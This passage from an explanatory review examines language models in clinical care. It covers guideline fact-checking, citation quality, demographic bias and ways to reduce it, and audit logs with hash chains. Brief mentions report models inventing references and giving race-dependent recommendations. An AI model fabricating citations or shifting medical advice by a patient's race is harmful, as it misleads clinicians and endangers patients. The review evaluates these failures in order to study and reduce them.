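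Vladika and colleagues tested the system on four sets of questions. One set came from real tumor boards, meetings where specialists decide how to treat a cancer patient. In the table, "wrong facts caught" is the share of wrong facts that the system marked as false. "Correct alarms" is the share of the system's "false" verdicts that a human confirmed.

| Questions | Answers improved | Answers worsened | Wrong facts caught | Correct alarms | Hallucinations caught |
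|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer, also used to choose the prompts | 20% | 8% | 78% | 66% | 50% |
| 60 on prostate and breast cancer | 10% | 0% | 47% | 100% | 38% |
| 40 tumor board cases | 50% | 7.5% | 46% | 85% | 25% |
| 65 on neurology | 7.7% | 3% | 52% | 86% | 0% |

The tumor board result is the most encouraging because those cases are closest to real practice. The system improved 20 of the 40 answers and made three worse. Simpler questions left less room for improvement, since the first answer could often come straight from a guideline passage. But only one scientist, under supervision, judged the tumor board answers. On the 60 cancer questions, which four physicians rated independently, the gain was only 10%.

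The system also missed more than half of the wrong facts in the tumor board answers. A doctor who saw "checked against guidelines" beside each fact could trust the errors it missed more than if the label weren't there.

The paper's abstract reports an 80% hallucination detection rate, but the rates in the table range from 0% to 50%. The 80% figure matches a separate comparison of models on the 50 prostate cancer questions, where Google's MedGemma 27B detected 80% of the hallucinations in its own answers. GPT-4o's detection rate there was 50%. The abstract gives the 80% beside the 50% improvement in tumor board answers, but that improvement came from GPT-4o, which detected only 25% of hallucinations in those cases.

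None of these percentages is precise. Hallucinations, one of several kinds of error the researchers counted, made up at most about 2% of the facts in GPT-4o's answers. That is roughly ten or fewer in each set, and no more than two in the neurology set, so we can conclude almost nothing from the 0% there.

Self-refine, a simpler method in which a model criticizes its own answer and then rewrites it, sometimes works better than fact-checking. On a separate test of how well answers follow guidelines, self-refine raised GPT-4o's score by 2.9 points and fact-checking raised it by 1.1. For the small model Llama 3.2 3B, fact-checking raised the score by 4.4 points and self-refine by 0.8. Fact-checking also links each fact to a guideline passage, which self-refine doesn't do, but the link is sometimes wrong. On the 60 cancer questions, the best linking method put the correct passage first 75% of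 the time and among the top three 92% of the time.

The whole process uses about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer, so it costs more and takes longer.

The system accepts the user's question as evidence, because no guideline contains the details of a particular patient. If the doctor asking about the man with chest pain had typed "probably a pulled muscle", the system might have counted that guess as a confirmed fact. The system also checks only what an answer states, so an answer that never mentions an ECG could pass with every fact marked true.

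### When accurate citations add up to weak evidence

Even when a cited source supports a claim, a doctor has to judge whether the source is good evidence, including whether it is recent enough. In a small test described in *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine* (2026), GPT-4o cited guidelines from 2022 and 2023, while Gemini 2.5 Flash relied mostly on ones from 2021 and 2022. DeepSeek-R1 cited the most recent sources but also invented a reference.

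Another concern is that several papers may describe the same trial, since researchers often publish a trial's main result first and then further analyses of the same patients. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether models count such papers as separate evidence.

One case concerned erenumab, a migraine drug. The model first received the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a different trial, ARISE. Only ARISE provides independent confirmation.

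When asked directly which trial was independent, GPT-5.5 identified it in all ten attempts for each of three drug treatments. But when asked in a separate request to weigh the evidence for a claim, it counted the later paper from the same trial as independent confirmation in all 15 attempts. It didn't make this mistake when the added text was an exact copy.

Suppose, for example, that a drug has a 10% chance of working before anyone tests it. A trial gives a positive result 80% of the time if the drug works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. After one positive trial, the chance that the drug works is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. After two independent positive trials, it is 97%. A second paper on the first trial may add useful detail, but it shouldn't raise the estimate to anywhere near 97%.

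Krishna and colleagues tested a fix for this error on two more treatments. They labeled each paper with its trial and told the model to group papers by trial before weighing them. GPT-5.5's error rate fell from four in five attempts to zero for both treatments, and the model still gave credit to the independent trials. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, made the mistake every time despite the instruction.

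The study covers only 14 hand-picked claims, so it can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. But it reveals a gap in the other checks. If a search returned four papers on the same trial, all four could exist, match their quotes and support the claim, and the answer could still present one trial's result as a consensus.

### Do readers open the citations?

Citations protect a patient only if someone reads the cited sources, and none of the studies discussed here measured how often readers do. Peng and Feng argue, without offering data, that citations may discourage checking because a row of links can look like proof that someone has already checked. They also point out that checking a source may take time, money or specialist knowledge that a patient doesn't have.

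Primary care doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (2026) said they judge an answer by the reliability of its sources, and that checking the references gives them a sense of security. Interviews can't show how often they check, or whether they compare the claim with the cited text or only glance at the journal's name.

An experiment with eye doctors suggests that some references go unchecked. In *Evolving Consultation* (2025), ophthalmologists answered clinical questions with help from ChatGPT-4o. In the assisted answers, 44% of the references were invented, compared with 5% when the model answered alone. The paper didn't test this difference statistically, and it suggests that the doctors may have replaced references to Japanese textbooks with new ones. Even so, doctors who had looked up every reference would have noticed that many did not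 exist.

In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* (2026), researchers needed 10 to 60 minutes per review to evaluate and fact-check the models' answers to its background questions. A doctor in a walk-in clinic rarely has that long. Exact quotes should make checking faster, but Zhang and colleagues measured only the quotes, not whether they saved readers time.

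Making an answer easier to check can also raise doctors' trust in it even if they don't check it. Vladika and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Adams and colleagues (2026) in which doctors trusted cancer treatment recommendations more when the system split them into separate claims and linked each to a guideline. More trust is an improvement only if doctors also get better at rejecting wrong advice. A trial could test this by giving doctors a mix of sound answers and answers that cite a real source that doesn't support them, then recording which links the doctors open and which advice they follow.

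## Which methods reduce bias, and does retrieval help?

No method tested so far reliably removes bias, and some can make it worse. Telling a model to ignore a patient's identity has had mixed results, removing the identity can reduce accuracy, and extra training has shrunk one gap while another grew. Retrieval looks more promising. In a November 2026 test of opioid doses, retrieving guidelines made three of four models treat patients of different races and sexes more alike, but made the fourth less consistent.

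A smaller gap between groups doesn't show that a method works unless the gap shrinks by more than it usually varies between runs and the answers stay accurate.

### Telling the model to be fair

The simplest remedy is a sentence in the prompt telling the model to be fair. Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024), in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this on eight models, using difficult cases from the medical journal JAMA. They wrote male, female and gender-neutral versions of each case and added five ethnicities. Each model answered with a plain prompt, with fairness instructions, and with those instructions plus a request to reason step by step.

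No prompt worked best for every model. Fairness instructions lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 3.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, so the gap between them hardly changed. With step-by-step reasoning added, its accuracy for men was 1.7 points higher than with the plain prompt, while its accuracy for women was 0.5 points lower.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have also responded unpredictably. In the triage audit by Young and Matthews, fairness instructions raised the flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral Small 3.2 and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano. They concluded that the instructions made these models more sensitive to gender. Without an instability floor for the same prompts, however, we can't rule out that the answers became less stable in general.

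An instruction can also reduce the gap between groups by shifting every group's answers away from what they should be. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three instructions: not to discriminate, to ignore race and gender, and to estimate what the decision would have been without them. All three partly reduced bias, but they moved the answers further from those the models gave when the prompt omitted race and gender.

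Suppose a model recommends an ECG for 73% of white patients, 60% of Black patients and 70% of patients whose race the prompt omits. An instruction that raised the first two rates to 90% would close the racial gap, but many patients would get a test that the model wouldn't have recommended without knowing their race.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning seemed to work better in a radiology study. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published quiz cases, each in eight versions that differed in the patient's race and sex. It found ten significant differences in accuracy with a plain prompt, four when the prompt asked the model to repeat and reconcile its diagnosis ten times, and none with step-by-step reasoning. Overall accuracy did not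 differ significantly between the prompts.

But 14 significant results out of 288 comparisons is about what chance alone would produce, since 5% of 288 is 14.4 and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The uneven split between prompts is suggestive, but many of the comparisons reused the same answers, so false positives would tend to cluster. The study doesn't establish that there was any bias that step-by-step reasoning could remove.

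### Removing identity from the prompt

Removing demographic details, such as the word "Black", from the input prevents a model from responding to them. In the triage audit, removing the name, age and gender almost stopped Gemini's answers from changing and evened out DeepSeek's changes between men and women. But it made Nemotron less accurate, lowering its agreement with the recorded triage levels from 0.44 to 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

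Losing the patient's age may explain part of that drop, because age affects how dangerous many symptoms are. Sex and pregnancy matter too. If a 25-year-old with lower abdominal pain could be pregnant, the cause could be a pregnancy growing outside the womb, which can be fatal. A hospital could remove names and race but keep age, sex and pregnancy, though its model could still rate women's chest pain as less urgent than men's.

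Deleting identity words may also leave many other clues in the text. Few of the hospital notes that Ahsan and Wallace studied stated the patient's race, yet a simple statistical model could partly predict it from the rest of the text. *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of anxiety detection in children's records, found that notes about boys and girls differed in information density as well as in gendered words. Replacing "he" and "she" would not change the density, so the researchers also tested removing less relevant sentences.

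*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical models lose accuracy when patients describe their illness in their own voices, even though the prompts don't include race or income. Rewriting every message in neutral language might help, but the software would have to recognize which words cause the bias. The models in Huang and colleagues' study of stigmatizing notes were poor at identifying such words. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026) recommends training a model specifically for the task.

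Some researchers argue that a model should sometimes respond to identity. *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers* tested models that read messages from patients on HIV drugs and identify what might keep them from taking their medicine. Adding race and gender changed 19% of the predictions of a model trained for the task and 18% of GPT-4.1's.

In the trained model, 65% of the changes were to the category "social situation", which is closely linked to HIV stigma. The paper suggests that this may be appropriate sensitivity, but it may equally be a stereotype, because the rest of the message was the same. Checking whether those patients faced more social barriers would help to decide which explanation is right.

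### Voting across identities

Another method keeps identity in the prompt but varies it. In the chest-pain case, software would send the doctor's question several times, each time with a different race or gender, and return the most common answer. *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems* (Ji, Zhang and Wang, 2025) tested this on four models with up to 12 versions of each question (four races by three genders). For open-ended questions, the software grouped similar answers and chose the largest group.

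The main result comes from testing DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small open model, on MedMCQA, a set of exam questions. With voting, the demographic parity gap, here the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups, fell from 0.13 to 0.07, and average accuracy rose from 18.7% to 22.9%.

These accuracies are too low to trust. Llama 3 8B scored only 8% to 14% across three multiple-choice tests, while guessing among the four options would get 25% right. Poor medical knowledge alone wouldn't normally produce scores so far below chance. The scoring software may have failed to read many answers and marked them wrong. If so, the gap between groups may partly reflect how answers were formatted.

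The remaining gap of 0.07 is also puzzling. If all the versions of a question share one vote, every group gets the same answer and therefore the same accuracy, so the gap must be zero. Ji and colleagues don't explain why it wasn't. They may have held separate votes, for example across genders within each race, which could leave a racial gap. Or they may have measured the gap on individual answers before the vote.

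Voting also accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers removed the vote but kept their other bias filters, the gap was 0.09, so the vote contributed 0.02. Combining several answers tends to cancel random variation even when the prompts don't mention different identities. A fair test would compare this method with a vote over repeated runs of one unchanged prompt.

Even a vote that worked perfectly could harm patients. If the model recommended rest for seven of the 12 versions of the chest-pain case, everyone would be told to rest, including the white man who would otherwise have had an ECG. Ji and colleagues warn that voting may hide clinically relevant differences between groups. A hospital would also have to pay for up to 12 answers to every question.

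### How retrieval can reduce or add bias

Retrieval could reduce bias by giving the model the same guideline for every patient. If the prompt for the man with chest pain included a rule that smokers with his symptoms need a same-day ECG, the model might rely less on associations from its training.

But retrieval could also add bias. The software searches with the text of the question, so changing "white" to "Black" can change which passages it finds. Ji and colleagues measured the overlap between the documents fetched for different identities, dividing the number of shared documents by the total number of distinct ones. The overlap ranged from 61% to 76% in their main results. For two lists of 15 passages, an overlap of 70% means about 12 are the same.

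Some of that difference might come from changing any word at all. The study had no control with an irrelevant change, such as to the patient's eye color. Less overlap also didn't go with more bias. A word-matching search for ten passages had an overlap of 72% and a parity gap of 0.12, while a search by meaning for 20 passages had an overlap of 63% and a gap of 0.06. Every version of the experiment used retrieval, so the study can't show whether retrieval increased or reduced bias.

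### The same patients with and without guidelines

Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Bossard (2026) tested retrieval in *Beyond Binary Audits*, using ten cases of pain after surgery from the Q-Pain dataset. They varied each case across eight combinations of race and sex and 20 combinations of risk factors, such as a history of schizophrenia or previous opioid use, for a total of 1,600 prompts per model. Each model answered with and without ten passages retrieved from a collection of 77 guidelines. The researchers left the patient's name, race and sex out of the search, so identity couldn't affect which passages the model received.

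The table shows how often all eight patients with the same case and risk factors got the same answer about dose. It also shows how often the models chose the dose a clinical expert had recommended. The researchers could check this only for the original cases, without added risk factors. In both tests, the models could choose a low, medium or high dose, or none of these.

| Model | Same answer for all eight, no guidelines | Same answer for all eight, with guidelines | Expert's dose, no guidelines | Expert's dose, with guidelines |
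|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.0% | 92.5% | 58.8% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 68.0% | 92.0% | 67.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 90.5% | 0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.0% | 69.0% | 10.0% | 56.3% |

GPT-4o mini's results show that consistency isn't enough. Without guidelines, the model treated patients almost identically, mostly because it chose the medium dose about 90% of the time. On the original cases, where the expert had recommended the low dose, it was nearly always wrong. Guidelines made it much more accurate but less consistent.

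The gains in accuracy may be specific to these cases, because the expert's answer was the low dose in all of them. Guidelines that simply made the models more cautious would raise both accuracy and consistency on this test. The test can't show whether the models would still give a higher dose to a patient who needed one. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison of five open models on ten biomedical datasets in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, and found that retrieval typically changed accuracy by only one or two points.

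Better consistency also doesn't mean that retrieval removed a bias against any group. Three of the four models showed no significant racial or sex differences overall, with or without guidelines. Llama 3.1 showed differences only without guidelines. However, about a quarter of its answers without guidelines contained no readable dose, and adding guidelines fixed nearly all of these, which may explain part of the improvement in consistency.

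Roy and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so some of the differences between the answers for the eight patients may be ordinary variation between runs. The benefit of guidelines also depended on the answer options. When GPT-5.4, the newest model tested (a March 2026 version), could choose only a low or high dose, it gave all eight patients the same answer 53.5% of the time both with and without guidelines.

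The order of the passages can also affect the answer. Prescribing an opioid was correct in all of the original cases, but GPT-5.4 agreed to it in only 86% of them when the passages were in reverse order, compared with 99% in random order. Identity words in a search could therefore affect an answer just by changing the order of the same passages. Leaving identity words out of the search avoids this and has little downside when race has no bearing on the treatment.

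Outside medicine, *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (Parihar et al., 2026) compared general social bias in Llama 3 8B before and after retrieval. According to its subtitle, external context helps and reasoning hurts, which is another reason to doubt that step-by-step reasoning reliably reduces bias. These results also come from single runs of one small model.

### Training a model to be less biased

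Developers can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. Benkirane and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 1,409 examples balanced by gender and ethnicity. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the model's accuracy was for each group than when the case left out the patient's gender or ethnicity.

| Patient | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
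|---|---|---|
| Female | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Male | +0.9 | −3.5 |
| Arab | −1.0 | +5.5 |
| Asian | −3.5 | +2.5 |
| Black | +2.5 | −2.4 |
| Hispanic | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| White | −3.5 | +1.5 |

The gap between men and women shrank from 1.6 to 1.0 points, but the gap between the ethnic groups with the highest and lowest accuracy grew from 6.0 to 7.9. Black patients went from having the highest accuracy to having the lowest. A method that reduces one bias can therefore make another worse, and an audit that tested only gender would have shown only an improvement.

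The changes may not be much larger than chance would produce. The ethnicity figures move in steps of about half a percentage point, which suggests roughly 200 cases per group. If so, the reversal for Black patients comes from a net change of about ten answers. A second round of training might produce a different pattern.

Preference training teaches a model to favor one of two answers over the other. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, used it in four steps:

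1. A teacher model, Google's Gemini, answers a medical question that doesn't mention the patient's identity.
2. Gemini adds a randomly chosen race, ethnicity or gender to the question, and the model in training answers the new version twice.
3. Software marks the answer closer in meaning to Gemini's as preferred and the other as rejected.
4. Training makes the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one.

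For each pair, training tries to reduce

loss = −log σ(a − b − γ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Here a is the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer, multiplied by a constant β, and b is the same quantity for the rejected answer. The constant γ sets how far ahead the preferred answer should be. If β is 2, γ is 1 and the averages are −0.8 and −1.0, the loss is 1.04. If training moves the averages to −0.6 and −1.4, the loss falls to 0.44.

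The researchers trained four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,500 EquityMedQA questions, then tested them on pain treatment, on referrals and scans, and on statements about patients in triage. Differences between groups shrank on all three tasks. Before training, one medical model, OpenBioLLM, had gaps of more than 15 percentage points on six of ten questions about scans. Accuracy on 500 biomedical research questions did not fall substantially, though such questions don't test patient care.

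The effect carried over to questions the models hadn't trained on, which is encouraging. But the differences in referrals and scans weren't statistically significant overall even before training, so part of the improvement could be noise. Poulain and colleagues acknowledge that the preferred answer isn't necessarily the fairer one. The models may have partly learned to imitate Gemini, including any bias that Gemini shows when no identity is given. The method requires access to a model's parameters, so a hospital couldn't use it on most leading models. The four models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

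Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can also give more weight to groups with fewer examples. *EQPO* (2025) did this for models that read medical images as well as text. Compared with ordinary training, it cut the largest gap between groups in F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by 42.7%. This is a relative reduction, so it doesn't show how large the gap was before or after. The method compares accuracy across groups of patients and doesn't check whether the same patient would get a different answer with another identity.

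### Asking a second model to look for bias

A hospital that can't retrain its model could have another model review the answers. *Using Large Language Models to Audit Model Healthcare Biases* (Ansari, Fanous and colleagues, Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing 2026) tested this on 1,146 answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, including 72 that clinical reviewers had labeled as biased. The reviewing model wrote a critique of each answer and then judged whether it was biased.

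Averaged over five ways of wording the request, GPT-4o flagged 58% of GPT-4's biased answers, and 23% of the answers it flagged were biased. GPT-4 had given 20 biased answers and 362 others, so GPT-4o flagged about 12 of the biased answers and about 38 of the others. Staff would have to read about 50 flagged answers and would still miss about eight biased ones.

GPT-4o caught every biased answer when the prompt asked it to work through the text in manageable parts, summarizing and analyzing along the way. Of the answers it flagged, 87% were biased. When asked to think step by step, it caught only 65% of the biased answers. Such a large gain from a small change in wording needs replication, especially since the human reviewers sometimes disagreed and another reviewer had to decide the label. The reviewing models, which also included GPT-3.5, Llama 3.3 and o1-mini, are all old.

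A reviewer that reads one answer at a time can't find a hidden bias like the one behind the muscle-strain answer. It would also need the answer for an otherwise identical white patient.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes an automated check of this kind. It compares a model's answer to a question that gives no demographic details with its answers to six versions that add a race and sex. In one case, the model's original explanation for a 25-year-old woman's double vision described a problem with the nerve pathways that coordinate the eyes. When the prompt described the patient as a Black woman, the explanation favored a tumor in the brainstem and played down multiple sclerosis. The check flagged this as possible stereotyping, but no human had confirmed it. A hospital could use such a check to select pairs of answers for a doctor to read, but the model would have to generate seven answers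 for every case.

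## What do provenance records and audit logs capture, and what do they miss?

A provenance record describes where a model and its data came from, and an audit log records the system's inputs and outputs for each answer. With both, a hospital can identify which model, instructions and documents produced an answer, but not why the model gave it. No controlled test has shown that keeping these records helps anyone detect or reduce bias. They are still useful against hidden bias, because a hospital needs them to rerun a case with the patient's race changed or to compare how different groups of patients fared.

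### A log entry for the chest-pain answer

Suppose the walk-in clinic belongs to a hospital that logs every answer its chatbot gives. The entry for the muscle-strain answer might look like this, with all details invented:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry and time | No. 48,213, Monday, November 9, 2026, 10:42 |
| User and patient | Doctor 117, patient 90331 |
| Model and version | ClinicModel 4, version of October 14, 2026 |
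| System instructions | Version 12: "Cite the guidelines provided. Avoid unnecessary emergency referrals." |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, seed 5521 |
| Input | "45-year-old Black man, tight ache in the middle of the chest since yesterday, when he carried boxes upstairs. Smoker…" |
| Retrieved passages | Chest-wall pain guideline, 2025 edition, passages 14, 15 and 22 |
| Output | "Most likely a strained chest muscle. Rest, a painkiller, and an appointment next week if the ache persists." |
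| Clinician's action | 10:46: changed "next week" to "Friday" and accepted the rest |

If the man has a heart attack on Thursday, a reviewer can quickly see from this entry that the instructions discouraged emergency referrals, the search returned nothing about heart attacks, and the prompt stated the patient's race. Any of these could have pushed the answer toward rest, but the entry doesn't show how much each one mattered.

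*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for such entries, called MedLog. Its nine fields cover most of the rows above and include one for the patient's outcome and one for internal material, such as a reasoning trace if the provider releases it. The software writes the first part of the entry before the model answers, so an entry exists even if the model crashes. It appends the rest later, so staff can add Thursday's heart attack when they hear of it.

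### How a hash chain exposes tampering

After a patient has a heart attack, someone might be tempted to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one character produces a completely different one. In a chain, the software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint.

In a toy version, a number stands for each entry's text, and each entry's fingerprint is the remainder after dividing (31 × previous fingerprint + entry's number) by 997. The first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

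| Entry | Number for its text | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 2 becomes 456 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbot's answer | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2. Doctor's edit | 455 | 187 | 188 |
| 3. Heart attack | 302 | 117 | 148 |

If someone alters the doctor's edit so that its number changes from 455 to 456, anyone who recomputes the chain gets 188 for that entry instead of the stored 187. If the forger also replaces 187 with 188, the third entry no longer matches, because its fingerprint should now be 148. To hide the change, the forger would have to recompute every later entry.

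Somebody who controls the whole file can do that. They can also delete the last few entries, which leaves a shorter chain that still passes verification. The hospital can guard against both by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to an outside party. If that party holds 117 and the hospital's file ends in 148, someone has changed the file.

Real systems use much stronger functions, such as SHA-256, which make it infeasible to find a different text with the same fingerprint. But even a perfect chain protects only what the software wrote. It can't reveal that an entry was wrong from the start or that some answers never reached the log.

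### Recording who approved what

The sample entry records the instruction to avoid unnecessary emergency referrals, but not who added it or whether anyone tested it first. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that covers such decisions. It runs from the choice of a model through training, testing and deployment to later incidents. It records technical events, approvals, waivers of normal safety rules, and formal statements, for example that a dataset's license allows its use. Each decision has a named owner and a reason.

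They illustrate the need with an invented health system whose software drafts visit notes. Months after the launch, staff notice delays in following up abnormal test results. To investigate, the staff need to know which software version and templates were in use, how often doctors accepted drafts with few edits, and who approved the wider rollout. In many organizations this information is scattered across emails, configuration files and vendor documents.

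Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library as a proof of concept. It logs training runs, datasets, requests to a running model and human decisions, links the records in a SHA-256 hash chain, and has a function to check the chain. They didn't test it in a hospital or measure whether it helped investigators. Other parts exist only as a design, including digital signatures for each organization and links between a vendor's log and a hospital's.

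For requests to a running model, the library stores fingerprints of the prompt and answer, with at most a short preview of the text. This protects privacy, and a reviewer who has a copy of the prompt can use the fingerprint to confirm that it is the right one. But no one can turn a fingerprint back into text, so a hospital that kept only fingerprints couldn't rerun the case.

### Datasheets, model cards and provenance graphs

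A reviewer wants some information that predates the hospital's use of the model. A datasheet describes a dataset, including where it came from, whom it covers and what is missing. A model card describes a model's intended use, test results and known weaknesses. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) adapts both for clinical text and adds a provenance graph that connects them.

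The graph follows PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. Its three basic elements are entities (such as a dataset or an answer), activities (such as a training run) and agents (the people or software responsible). The chest-pain answer would be an entity produced by the model call, an activity that used other entities, including the prompt and the retrieved passages. A reviewer could follow the links back from the answer to the model version, then to the training run and its datasets. That would show what the developer trained the model on, but not which particular training texts influenced the answer.

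Imanov and colleagues measure how complete the documents are by the share of required fields that developers have filled in. If developers filled in 39 of a model's 40 required fields, the score would be 97.5%, even if the empty field was accuracy by race. They therefore recommend listing the missing fields and releasing a model only when the score is 100%.

Complete documentation can still be wrong. In Imanov and colleagues' worked example, two tables give the same four rates of near-duplicate notes, one as shares of the training notes and the other as shares of the test notes. A completeness score would count the field as filled whether or not the rates were correct. The researchers warn of "transparency theater", meaning rich documentation that nobody verifies.

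They specified the documents and filled them in for a collection of 498,000 synthetic notes and a small model that finds identifying details and assigns billing codes. The model doesn't answer medical questions, and they describe its benchmark scores as placeholders. The example therefore shows what the documents look like, but not whether using them makes a model safer or fairer.

### What hospitals have learned from their logs

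MedLog has the most evidence from real care. Noori and colleagues used it at four sites, but only the San Diego site involved a language model. There, Llama 3.1 8B read hospital notes to help report on the quality of sepsis care. It answered each question seven times, and the software took the majority answer.

Over three months, the log collected 3,766 records on 48 patients. On average, 95.4% of pairs of repeated answers matched. Agreement was 100% on whether the patient was pregnant but 86.4% on whether there was an infection, a question that required the model to interpret free text. Agreement rates are useful for deciding which answers a person should check, but they aren't evidence of accuracy or fairness, because a biased model can give the same biased answer seven times. Noori and colleagues write that the San Diego records were also used to test for differences between patient groups,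 but report no results by group.

The clearest findings came from Bern, where a different kind of model warned intensive care staff of organ failure. The log held 223,840 predictions for 212 admissions. It showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission, which confirmed the staff's complaint about these early alarms. The hospital then stopped sending them to doctors.

The Bern log also showed a fault that staff could not see. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as their last blood test got older. A doctor might have taken the falling score as a sign of improvement, when it meant that nobody had tested the patient's blood for a day. Earlier tests on stored data had found that older blood tests had only a minor effect.

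The Bern pilot also compared the model's performance for men and women using AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a case that leads to organ failure than to one that doesn't. For circulatory failure, it was 0.87 for men and 0.81 for women. In one 18-day period the gap reached 0.31 and briefly triggered a warning, but Noori and colleagues thought this probably reflected small numbers. The pilot included only 64 women.

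In New York, a model used to predict which patients would miss appointments put the rate for evening appointments at 31.7%, but the actual rate was 58.5%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the 2.9 million records, so an overall average would have hidden the error. An average could hide errors for a small minority group in the same way. The fourth pilot, in Vietnam, had 14 men and one woman, too few to compare the sexes.

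Other hospitals use logs mainly to study their staff's use of AI. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a tool that searches and summarizes patient records across several hospitals. The study used logs to examine adoption, the tasks that staff requested, differences between professions and the demand for computing power. These measures don't show whether the tool treats patients equally.

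### Reconstructing one incident

To investigate Thursday's heart attack, the hospital needs the complete entry for Monday's answer and a record of what the doctor did with it. If she typed the case into a chatbot on her own phone instead of using the hospital's system, the hospital has no entry. Noori and colleagues list this as a limitation of MedLog.

A log can also fail to show which version of a hosted model produced an answer, because the hospital can record only the version name that the provider's service returns. If the provider changes the model, its safety filters or its hidden instructions without changing that name, two log entries could show the same version even though different systems produced the answers.

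A partial solution is to send the model the same set of test cases every week. If the answers change by more than the instability floor, something in the system has probably changed. Similar monitoring worked for another kind of software at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organization that tracked the inputs to a model predicting hospital admissions. In mid-2023 it noticed a shift in the results of one blood test and traced it to a new testing kit that laboratories had adopted in March.

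Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't explain why the model gave its answer, because, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, an audit trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. In the chest-pain case, the hospital would know that the model received the word "Black" before it recommended rest. But the model also received every other word in the prompt before then, so the order wouldn't show whether "Black" affected the recommendation.

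### Replaying the case with a different race

To test whether race affected the answer, the hospital can run the logged case again with "white" in place of "Black". It needs the full prompt, the settings, the text of the retrieved passages and access to the same model version. Passage numbers alone aren't enough if someone has since updated the guideline. Providers also retire old models, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

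A single rerun would prove little, because answers vary between runs. If the model's rates of recommending an ECG were again 73% for the white patient and 60% for the Black patient, the hospital would need to run each version about 200 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Using the logged seed might reproduce the original answer, but it wouldn't show how often the model recommends an ECG for either patient.

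The hospital also has to decide whether to reuse Monday's passages or let the software search again. Both are useful, because reusing the passages tests only the model, while a new search tests the whole system, including whether the patient's race affects which passages come up.

Replaying the case enough times can show that race changes the odds that the model fails to recommend an ECG, but it can't show that race changed Monday's answer. In the example, the model fails to recommend an ECG in 40 of every 100 runs with the Black patient and 27 of every 100 with the white patient. Race accounts for the difference of 13, but nobody can tell whether Monday's answer was one of those 13 or would have been the same for a white man.

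One case also can't show how widespread the bias is. To measure that, the hospital could run a full paired audit on a few hundred cases from its log. This may be the best use of a log against hidden bias, because the cases would come from the hospital's own patients and be written the way its doctors write.

### Comparing outcomes between groups of patients

A hospital can also look for bias without rerunning the model, by comparing its recommendations and patients' outcomes across groups. To do this, the hospital needs to link each answer to the patient's race, sex and other details, and to later diagnoses.

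If the model recommended ECGs at the rates above and 13% of the hospital's chest-pain patients were Black, the hospital would need about 960 chest-pain patients, about 125 of them Black, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Detecting smaller gaps, or gaps affecting narrower groups such as older Black women, would take far more patients.

These would also be different people, so a gap in rates might reflect different medical needs, and similar rates might occur despite unequal treatment, as DeepSeek's admission rates did in the triage audit.

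Missing data can hide a bias too. If a hospital doesn't know some patients' race, or staff guessed it, comparisons by race may be wrong. Imanov and colleagues recommend recording how each demographic detail was obtained and whether it is missing more often for some patients. Outcomes can also be missing. If the man with chest pain is treated for his heart attack at another hospital, the first hospital's log may not include it, so resting at home may appear to have worked.

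*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes organizing hospital monitoring around the tasks models perform, such as summarizing or classifying. One of its checks uses expert reviewers, other language models and bias tests to look for stigmatizing language. This check could catch an insulting phrase in a note, but the muscle-strain answer contains no offensive language.

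### Privacy, storage and staff time

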